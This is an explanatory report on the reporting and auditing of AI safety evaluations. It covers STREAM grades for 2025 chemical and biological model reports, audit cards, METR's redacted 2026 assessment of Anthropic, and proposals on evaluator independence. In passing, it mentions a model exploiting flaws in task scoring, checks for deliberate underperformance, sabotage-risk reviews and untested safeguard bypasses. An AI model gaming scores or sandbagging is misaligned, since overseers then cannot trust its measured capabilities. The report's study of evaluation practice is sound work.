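These arrangements still require readers to trust someone. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. If an evaluator's methods are weak, its attestation adds little to the developer's own claims.

Outside evaluators can also publish their own test results. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, has published reports separately from developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It plans to keep doing so where this helps transparency, according to its principles for model assessment. Its assessment of some later OpenAI models describes the answer formats and discloses that SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could bypass the safeguards. SecureBio was therefore unsure whether the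 safeguards would withstand a highly motivated person. STREAM's criterion 3(ii) requires this kind of information.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades describe what they disclosed without it. The three reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little about chemical and biological tests to grade.

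For most tests, two of the authors separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because time was short. All three authors then discussed every grade and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, so the exercise is a poor test of whether its criteria are reasonable. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades. This let the companies point out details that the graders had missed, but also argue for better grades. Reed and colleagues published the reasons for each grade, so outsiders can check for both problems. The paper gives no statistic for how often the graders agreed, although STREAM's criterion 2(iv-c) calls for one when people grade a test.

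The table shows the counts given in the paper's text. They include criteria that a report met only in part.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, its best result | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-related knowledge, its joint best results | 5 of 19 | 26% |

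The totals for ProtocolQA and LAB-Bench may be swapped. ProtocolQA is open-ended and needs a grader, so with a human baseline 23 criteria should apply to it, not 20. LAB-Bench is multiple-choice, so its total should be 20, not 23. If the totals are swapped, Claude 4's best result is 55% and o3's is 48%. The difference between these two reports is therefore too uncertain to rank them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's report is clearly behind both.

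The three reports had different strengths. All of them covered a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Reed and colleagues therefore recorded the best grade that any report achieved on each criterion. At least one report fully satisfied 8 of the 23 criteria, and another 8 were satisfied only partly, so a report that combined the best of all three would earn 12 of 23 points. Developers could improve a great deal by copying each other, but they would still be far from meeting the standard.

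No report met the remaining seven criteria, even in part. The paper discusses three of them and leaves the other four to a chart and accompanying files. Using the numbering in STREAM's own table, the three are:

- **1(iii), an example item and answer.** Developers may fear revealing dangerous information or contaminating future models. Reed and colleagues reply that developers can remove the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and that one published question contaminates far less than a whole benchmark.
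- **3(iii), details of elicitation.** Many reports give some basic information, but not enough to show whether a better setup would have raised the score. Security or commercial value might explain the omission. However, the graders would have accepted an attestation instead.
- **6(ii), the results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but not how a combination of results would have led to a higher risk level. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for its own internal use.

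The last omission is probably the most serious, because without such conditions a company can explain away any single worrying result. A reasonable argument against fixed rules is that the science is young and a company may need to weigh the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose that the company publish an indicative set of results, which it could later revise with an explanation.

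Anthropic's report also included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but described the content only in general terms. Without example items, readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a series of steps, which would have very different implications for risk. The small number of questions also makes scores imprecise, since a score of about 50% would have a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%.

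### The virology test: the same models, two formats

OpenAI's report on o3 included an early variant of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's format, the model chooses a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct option. In SecureBio's tests using this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

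The harder format can magnify a small difference between models. Suppose each question has five options, and a model judges each option independently with the same chance q of being right. It gets the whole question right with probability

$$P = q^5$$

If q is 0.85, P is about 44%, and if q is 0.81, P is about 35%. In this simplified case, a four-point difference in accuracy on single options would produce the whole nine-point gap. The size of the gap depends on the format, so it does not directly measure how much more virology o3 knows.

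Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. This is possible, but 59% would be a low ceiling, and the tests also differed in ways other than format. The early variant used slightly different questions, and OpenAI and SecureBio ran their tests separately. Chance could also have hidden a modest improvement in OpenAI's results.

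Chance could also affect the nine-point gap. For the gap to be statistically significant, each model would have to answer about 225 questions if the models were given separate sets, or about 113 if they were given the same questions and their scores had a correlation of 0.5. Readers therefore need the details covered by criteria 2(i) and 4(ii) to interpret either pair of scores.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, which is the minimum under criterion 2(ii). Full credit would have required it to explain any departure from the designer's recommended method, but SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. OpenAI could still have warned readers that an easier format might hide progress. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, a laboratory-protocol benchmark that it had converted to an open-ended format.

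The comparison paper has a similar problem in its own example about human baselines. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. For virology, however, the experts had taken the test in a harder format than Gemini. A caption discloses this, but the chart still makes Gemini look better against virologists than a fair comparison would.

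### Model reports and advice from 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended grading newer ones. Nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for 2026 model reports, and the standard still seems to be at version 1. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project from Dhar and colleagues' *EvalCards*, compares STREAM with other reporting frameworks but does not class it as a tool for continuously monitoring what developers publish. Three people graded the 2025 reports by hand, which is hard to keep up when companies release new models every few months.

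Some recent reports contain details that STREAM covers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) links its tests to two outcomes: medium-impact chemical and biological weapons reaching people with low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons reaching highly skilled people. Criterion 1(i) requires this kind of information. Meta also explains that it combined the results of repeated runs, and warns that giving models high-quality tools may hide differences between them in other settings. These examples do not show that Meta followed the standard, or how its report would score overall.

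In November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*. Its advice is broader than STREAM because it covers designing and running safety evaluations as well as reporting them. *Building strong safety evaluations* points out that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on evaluations that somebody built, so the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. As evidence that evaluations are easy to game, it cites work including Singh and colleagues' audit of Chatbot Arena.

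The advice also concerns a different kind of test from STREAM's benchmarks. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. Such an evaluation mainly tests whether the model did the right thing with a given input. STREAM's benchmarks measure what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

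How to report refusals depends on whether a test measures capability or safety. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its capability score is 45% if refusals count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded. The higher figure may be closer to what an attacker could obtain, although the model might do worse on the questions it refused. A safety evaluation would count the 40 refusals as successes and the 45 correct answers as failures. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that gives only "45%" without explaining the purpose of the test and how refusals were scored.

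A capability test should include a model version with few or no safeguards, whereas a safety evaluation should use the version the public will get. Much of STREAM would still apply to both, including its criteria for reporting the number of items, the grader's accuracy, the uncertainty and the exact model tested. Claiming that one model is safer than another also requires testing both on the same questions in the same format, as the virology scores show.

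*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse risky biology requests, cites a June 2026 report on a common standard for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse. The report comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Reed and Righetti work. A developer that wants to show a model is safe to release needs evidence about both the model's capabilities and its safeguards, because strong safeguards matter most when the model is capable of serious harm.

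## Audit cards: reporting who evaluated, with what access and for whom

STREAM covers a test and its result in detail, but includes little about the people who ran the test, such as who chose them, who paid them and how long they had access to the model. In 2025, Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues proposed the audit card, a framework for reporting these details. They use "audit" for any systematic evaluation of an AI model by an organisation, including a company's tests of its own model, and "auditor" for any evaluator.

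### How a sound test can mislead

Staufer and colleagues argue that readers can learn little from even a rigorous evaluation if its report is selective or obscure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every 1,000. An evaluator with time for 200 conversations has about an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, compared with about 5% for an evaluator with time for 3,000. Both could use the same careful method and truthfully report that they found nothing, but the second result is much better evidence of safety.

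Staufer and colleagues also want reports to address "opinion shopping", a practice known from financial auditing in which a client looks for an auditor who will give a favourable verdict. If a developer hired five evaluators, gave each time for 3,000 conversations and published only the most favourable report, the chance of a clean result would rise from 5% to about 22%, even if every evaluator were honest. Private testing at Chatbot Arena created the same kind of bias.

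Readers may struggle to find out what an evaluation consisted of. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work. They warn that without a clear understanding of audit practices, claims that a product has been audited are hard to verify and may make harm worse.

### What goes on the card

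Evaluators follow three principles throughout the card. They justify their choices, state their assumptions and disclose the limitations of their work. The card then has six features:

| Feature | Main items to report |
|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | Expertise in the subject, experience with similar systems, certifications, training for this evaluation, and the perspectives and backgrounds represented in the team |
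| What they evaluated | Exact version, parts included and excluded, tools and scaffold, the threats of concern, plans for repeat tests, and what would make the finding out of date |
| How they evaluated it | Design of the test, why it measures the ability or risk in question, and how to interpret the scores |
| Access and resources | Level of access to the model, documents provided, anything off limits, computing budget, time allowed and number of evaluators |
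| Integrity | How the evaluators were found and chosen, ties to the developer, past and present pay, bonuses that depend on results, and confidentiality agreements |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work and how they settled disagreements, how readers can submit corrections, a plain summary, and what the public version leaves out |

Evaluators' access ranges from black-box, where they see only the model's inputs and outputs, to white-box, where they can also examine its internal workings. Staufer and colleagues point out that red-teaming results can differ dramatically between the two.

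The item on outdated findings is unusual among reporting frameworks. An evaluator might write that a result no longer holds once the developer gives the model web access. Officials could then tell when they need a new test, instead of relying on an old result because nobody has withdrawn it.

Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to other work, including BetterBench, for the details of a test's method. The card's main contribution is therefore its features on evaluators, access and integrity, which the benchmark checklists barely cover.

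The full checklist has a gap on opinion shopping. It includes several questions about how the evaluators were selected, but none about whether the developer commissioned other evaluations and kept them private. An evaluator may not know this, so the developer would have to disclose it.

### How Staufer and colleagues built the card

Staufer and colleagues first searched for research on AI evaluations and their reporting, but found only eight relevant papers. They widened the search to related subjects, such as transparency and the social effects of technology, which brought the total to 25 works. They listed 24 aspects of an evaluation's context and scored how much attention each work gave to each aspect, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a central argument. After four rounds of revision and advice from experts, they grouped the aspects into the principles and features.

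Few of the 25 works scored discussed evaluators' incentives. Twelve discussed evaluators' level of access, at least as a minor point, but only four discussed contracts or pay. The items on pay therefore rest more on the judgement of Staufer and colleagues and their advisers than on an existing consensus.

They also interviewed ten experts for half an hour each. Two of these interviews were off the record and were left out of the analysis. Of the other eight interviewees, four worked for outside evaluators, one for an AI developer and one for a government, and two were policy researchers.

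Three interviewees said that people judge evaluators mostly by reputation, based on informal impressions of their earlier work. This can work while the field is small enough for everyone to know each other, but it gives officials and customers no way to assess an unfamiliar evaluator.

### What published reports disclose

Staufer and colleagues scored published evaluation reports on the same scale from 0 to 2. Versions of their paper cover either 20 reports and 25 earlier works or 24 reports and 28 works. The figures here are for the 20 reports.

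The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on scope, meaning what the evaluators tested, with an average of 1.25. They scored much lower on access and resources (0.35) and lowest on integrity (0.15).

Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the access or resources that evaluators had, and only 3 gave details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those 3 tended to describe the contracts of people who took the test for a human baseline rather than those of evaluators. The average scores of 0.35 and 0.15 work out to one point for each of these reports, which implies that none got full marks for either feature.

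Four reports stated whether anyone had reviewed the work or checked its quality before publication, and five offered the public a way to send feedback or corrections. None specified what would make its findings out of date.

A three-point scale loses a lot of detail, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, and 20 reports are too few to compare types of evaluator. But the scoring method is unlikely to explain the low scores for integrity, because 17 of the reports gave no details about it.

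Later evidence suggests the problem has persisted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on third-party audits as inconsistent, even between reports from the same developer, and cites analyses that found that its quality had declined. Developers' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Some evaluators and companies publish details separately, so readers may have to piece together an account from several documents.

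### Laws, guidance and company policies

Staufer and colleagues also examined whether 21 governance frameworks required or encouraged evaluators to disclose more. They gave a framework one point for each principle or feature that it required or recommended reporting. A framework that only stressed the importance of independence, for example, got no point for it. The table adds up the individual scores.

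| Principle or feature | Laws and official frameworks (6) | Other guidance (9) | Company policies (6) | All (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Assumptions | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Limitations | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Who | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| What | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| How | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Access and resources | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrity | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Review | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

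Most of the frameworks call for AI models to be assessed but are much less clear about who should do it, when and how. Evaluators' access to models is the most neglected feature. Only the EU's rules and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, got a point for it. No company policy did, although companies decide how much access evaluators get.

Of the six laws and official frameworks, only the EU's rules scored points outside "what" and "review", and even that score may be generous. Staufer and colleagues scored the EU's AI Act together with the third draft of its code of practice. Their appendix explains that the draft provided for checks on conflicts of interest but did not specify that developers must report them in the model report. Without the point for these checks, none of the six would cover integrity.

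The table describes early 2025, when Brazil's bill had not become law, the EU code and xAI's policy were drafts, and President Biden's executive order had been repealed. Staufer and colleagues scored company policies by a slightly different rule, based on whether the company disclosed the feature, so that column is not strictly comparable with the others.

### A card for the joint government test of o1

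In December 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, one of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. The institutes released a short public overview and a longer technical report. This card is based on the overview, the version most officials and journalists would read.

| Feature | What the overview discloses | What it leaves out |
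|---|---|---|
| Who | Engineers, scientists and subject specialists on the staff of both institutes | How many there were, and their individual qualifications |
| What | A version of o1 from before its release, tested for abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development | What would make the findings out of date |
| How | Questions and agent tasks, with earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models for comparison | What score would indicate a serious danger |
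| Access and resources | A limited period before release, with finite resources | The number of days and the computing budget |
| Integrity | The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the release | The terms of access, and whether OpenAI could request changes |
| Review | No account of a review, although Staufer and colleagues cite the evaluation as one that reported a quality check | Who the reviewers were, and what they changed |
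| Limitations | The findings are preliminary, and a version better at using tools might score higher | How much higher the scores might be |

The overview discloses its main weakness, which is that the tested version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and software to help the model recover from errors, but a low score on an agent task might still reflect these faults rather than a lack of ability.

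The missing number of days matters for the same reason. "Limited" could describe three days, in which evaluators might have tried only one or two ways around the faults, or six weeks, in which they could have tried many.

The gap under integrity is harder to interpret. Government staff have no obvious financial reason to favour OpenAI, but they needed the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model. If the overview had stated that OpenAI could correct factual errors but not change conclusions, readers would have had less reason to worry about this dependence.

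### Cost, confidentiality and privacy

Filling in a card takes time that evaluators could spend on testing. The full checklist has about 70 questions, and Staufer and colleagues accept that the extra work could be hard for small organisations or when a release date is close. They present the checklist as a flexible guide, with the most important questions first in each section. The AAIMES Network recommends that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact.

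An interviewee at an AI developer said that some evaluators believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work. This explains the pattern of omissions better than the effort of reporting does. Evaluators already know who paid them, when they got access and what they signed, and could write this down in an hour. Describing a test's method takes much longer, yet reports do that more often.

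Confidentiality agreements are a more serious obstacle, and evaluators and companies have disagreed over what may be published. The card partly solves this, because an evaluator can disclose that an agreement exists without revealing what it protects. This fails if the agreement itself is secret, as Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI on FrontierMath was at first. Interviewees also pointed out that companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily. An evaluator that insists on publishing its terms may lose the work to one that does not, so evaluators probably need a rule that applies to all of them to solve this problem.

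Established auditing has rules for reporting limits on access. *Report Content*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, explains that a complete report states what the auditors did and did not do, and describes any limits on their work caused by restricted access to records. A similar rule for AI evaluations would fill in much of the access row in the o1 card without exposing OpenAI's trade secrets.

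The items on evaluators' backgrounds raise a privacy problem. Staufer and colleagues recommend giving demographic information only in aggregate, but in a team of three, even a summary can identify someone. People who test whether models help with weapons may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A report can still describe relevant qualifications without naming anyone, for instance that two of the testers had worked in virology laboratories for ten years. Demographic details matter more in user studies, where evaluators' backgrounds may affect how they interpret people's behaviour, and a report on a coding test could reasonably omit them.

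Publishing every card for a company's internal tests could backfire. *Independent evaluations*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warns that pressure to allow outside scrutiny may discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. It also notes that companies may be more forgiving of their own systems than outsiders would be. A company could instead give the full card to a regulator and publish a shorter version, which would preserve some outside scrutiny without making every internal criticism public.

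A completed audit card can still be false. Staufer and colleagues reply that other fields deal with false reports through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Investigators could, for instance, use financial records to check an evaluator's declaration that the developer has never paid it.

An audit card also has to reach people who can act on it. Two interviewees said that policymakers have little time or technical background and tend to read evaluation reports at a high level, so for now the reports mostly serve other evaluators. A table as short as the one for o1 could fit on the first page of a report, whereas few officials would read 70 answers.

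## What outside evaluators may publish about AI companies

An audit card can disclose the terms on which an evaluator worked, but those terms also determine how much of the evidence the public sees. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic, the evaluator METR had unusually deep access to the company and published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

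AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If this greatly speeds up research, a company could have far more capable systems in-house than outsiders realise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic.

METR's work on Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and took no payment, but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes training metrics, the computing power used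 in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and a grader can check the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

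METR also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues found that most published evaluations leave out such disclosures. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What Anthropic redacted

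Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better training methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

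Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, gave the same reason for the redactions. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

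Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions probably mattered more in the November report because it was about how quickly a company improves its models, which is information competitors could use, whereas the earlier reports were about whether models might misbehave.

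Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This could be a more serious restriction than redaction, because an independent evaluator has at least seen redacted evidence, whereas nobody independent completed this check. The public knows about the change only because METR disclosed it.

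### What a reader can still check

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
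| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. A sceptical reader could therefore accept all the public benchmark evidence and still believe the pace had barely changed.

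Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation fails once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased internal models. Outsiders can't run those models, so they have to trust the scores.

METR's overall range is about as wide as the range from the benchmark analyses. The two are not strictly comparable, but the redacted evidence does not seem to have made METR's overall estimate much more precise. That evidence may be more useful for judging what caused the acceleration and whether anything will slow it down.

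The uncertainty about the cause is large. If the pace is *A* times the old one and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, AI has added

$$s\,(A - 1)$$

times the old pace. With *A* = 2 and *s* = 0.8, AI adds 0.8. With the same share, it adds only 0.24 if *A* is 1.3, but 1.6 if *A* is 3. The share is uncertain too, and some of the public evidence about it is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Researchers may still have to wait for training runs, however quickly they can set up experiments.

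Reports that repeat a conclusion without its evidence can easily omit its limits. In its one-sentence summary, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the figure "around twice as quickly" but leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### How Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

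METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was literally true, but estimates of this kind are far too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2, and readers could not know how close the figure was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected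 from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR has published criticism of Anthropic even though the company has a right to redact. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

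### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

After the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter in September 2026 on the terms of that work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. The table compares them with METR's November assessment.

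| Condition | What the letter calls for | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on findings | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, took no payment and disclosed a team member's job offer |
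| Several evaluators | Companies embed multiple organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree | One organisation did this assessment, and it disclosed that its team was not unanimous |
| Openness | Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. Companies limit confidentiality agreements and allow the release of evidence after limited redactions | METR disclosed its access and terms, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
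| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after unflattering findings | METR warned that criticism could affect its future access |
| Access | Evaluators can use the same systems, data and tools as senior staff who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one-to-one | METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse requests |

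The condition on payment allows a company to pay its evaluators, provided the amount does not depend on what they find. The rule about other business could exclude more organisations. For example, Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and under the letter Accenture could do no other significant business with Anthropic.

The openness condition might not have prevented Anthropic's redactions, because it permits redactions that protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, as well as security, public safety, privacy and customers' information. Anthropic could argue that its research methods qualify. The letter does not specify who decides whether an interest is critical, and in METR's case Anthropic decided alone. The letter does require a time limit on the redaction process, which would stop a company from delaying publication indefinitely.

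None of the five conditions mentions companies cancelling part of an agreed evaluation. The letter calls for protection against interference in general terms, but a specific rule would be easier to enforce. Such a rule could require companies to agree to the scope in writing and let evaluators publish any later change, along with the company's reason for it.

The letter gives the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to turn such conditions into defined terms. Evaluators can adopt AEF-1 for their own work, and the early adopters that the letter links to, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, are all evaluators. Adopters can promise to be open about their terms, but they need the company's agreement to the terms themselves. The letter is addressed to AI companies and concerns evaluators who work inside them. It presents its list as incomplete and calls for enforced standards, which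 implies that voluntary adoption by evaluators is not enough.

Several signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit if companies had to host evaluators. They signed in a personal capacity, alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have less to gain. The letter states that embedded evaluators should not replace greater public transparency or wider access for independent researchers.

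### The developers' versions

OpenAI's guidance concentrates on the test rather than the relationship between evaluator and company. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators first state what kind of claim they are testing. Like ARC Prize, OpenAI separates tests of a model's best performance from comparisons under equal conditions, and adds that a test of safeguards should match the skill and resources of the attacker it represents. The playbook then lists what reports should disclose, subject to security and confidentiality:

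- the claim and the content of the test
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including attempts, time, cost and, where relevant, the expected cost of each success
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- the checks for anything that could distort the result, such as contamination, refusals or deliberate underperformance

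These items can change a conclusion. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or scoring. The UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the playbook recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound.

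The list does not include who paid the evaluator, who chose it or who approved the report. An evaluator could follow it completely and leave out everything in the letter's first condition. OpenAI had addressed some of this earlier, in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. It also published extracts from its contracts, which restrict publication more than METR's agreement with Anthropic did:

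| Question | METR's terms at Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI's contract extracts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the company do before publication? | Redact non-public information | Approve or refuse the publication in writing |
| What is confidential? | Any non-public information that Anthropic chooses to redact | Results from unreleased models, and the terms of the contract itself, among other things |
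| Can the evaluator disclose restrictions? | Yes, including whether they affected the findings | The extracts give no such right |

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts is useful because evaluators make mistakes, but a company can point out errors without the power to refuse publication. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review, so it does approve publications, but a list of published reports can't show whether it has blocked others. The extracts are illustrative, and one does not treat results from publicly released models as confidential, so terms may differ between evaluators.

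The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, describes its members' practices in a report on third-party assessments. Internal teams carry out the two main assessments, first of a model's capabilities and then of the measures that reduce its risks. Outsiders can support either one by confirming the company's claims, testing the robustness of its methods or adding expertise. The Forum recommends such support "where appropriate", whereas the letter's signatories want every leading company to host evaluators.

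Funding is also a difficulty, because even an evaluator paid a fixed fee may fear losing the next contract. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that companies pay into a common fund, starting with contributions from the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole unless people outside it decided how to spend the money.

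### Secure access or public evidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can never be enough for the most capable systems, because some details are legitimately confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. They expect the problem to grow, since companies may use their most dangerous models only internally and may publish less about risks that criminals could exploit. They propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information and letting them publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would see the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

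The proposal has four assurance levels, which tell readers how much to rely on a conclusion. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 involves more non-public information and an assessment of the whole company, and is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Under the proposal, the information auditors see would include how a company allocates its computing power, which Anthropic's cancelled check would have covered.

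Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

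Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety practices, which they struggle to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

Both sides accept some of the other's argument. Cotra acknowledges that companies will need some redactions and that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face left out its prompts and code. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need meaningful standards. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to keep accounts. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on how to measure the acceleration of research or the risk of losing control, so their conclusions depend more on personal judgement.

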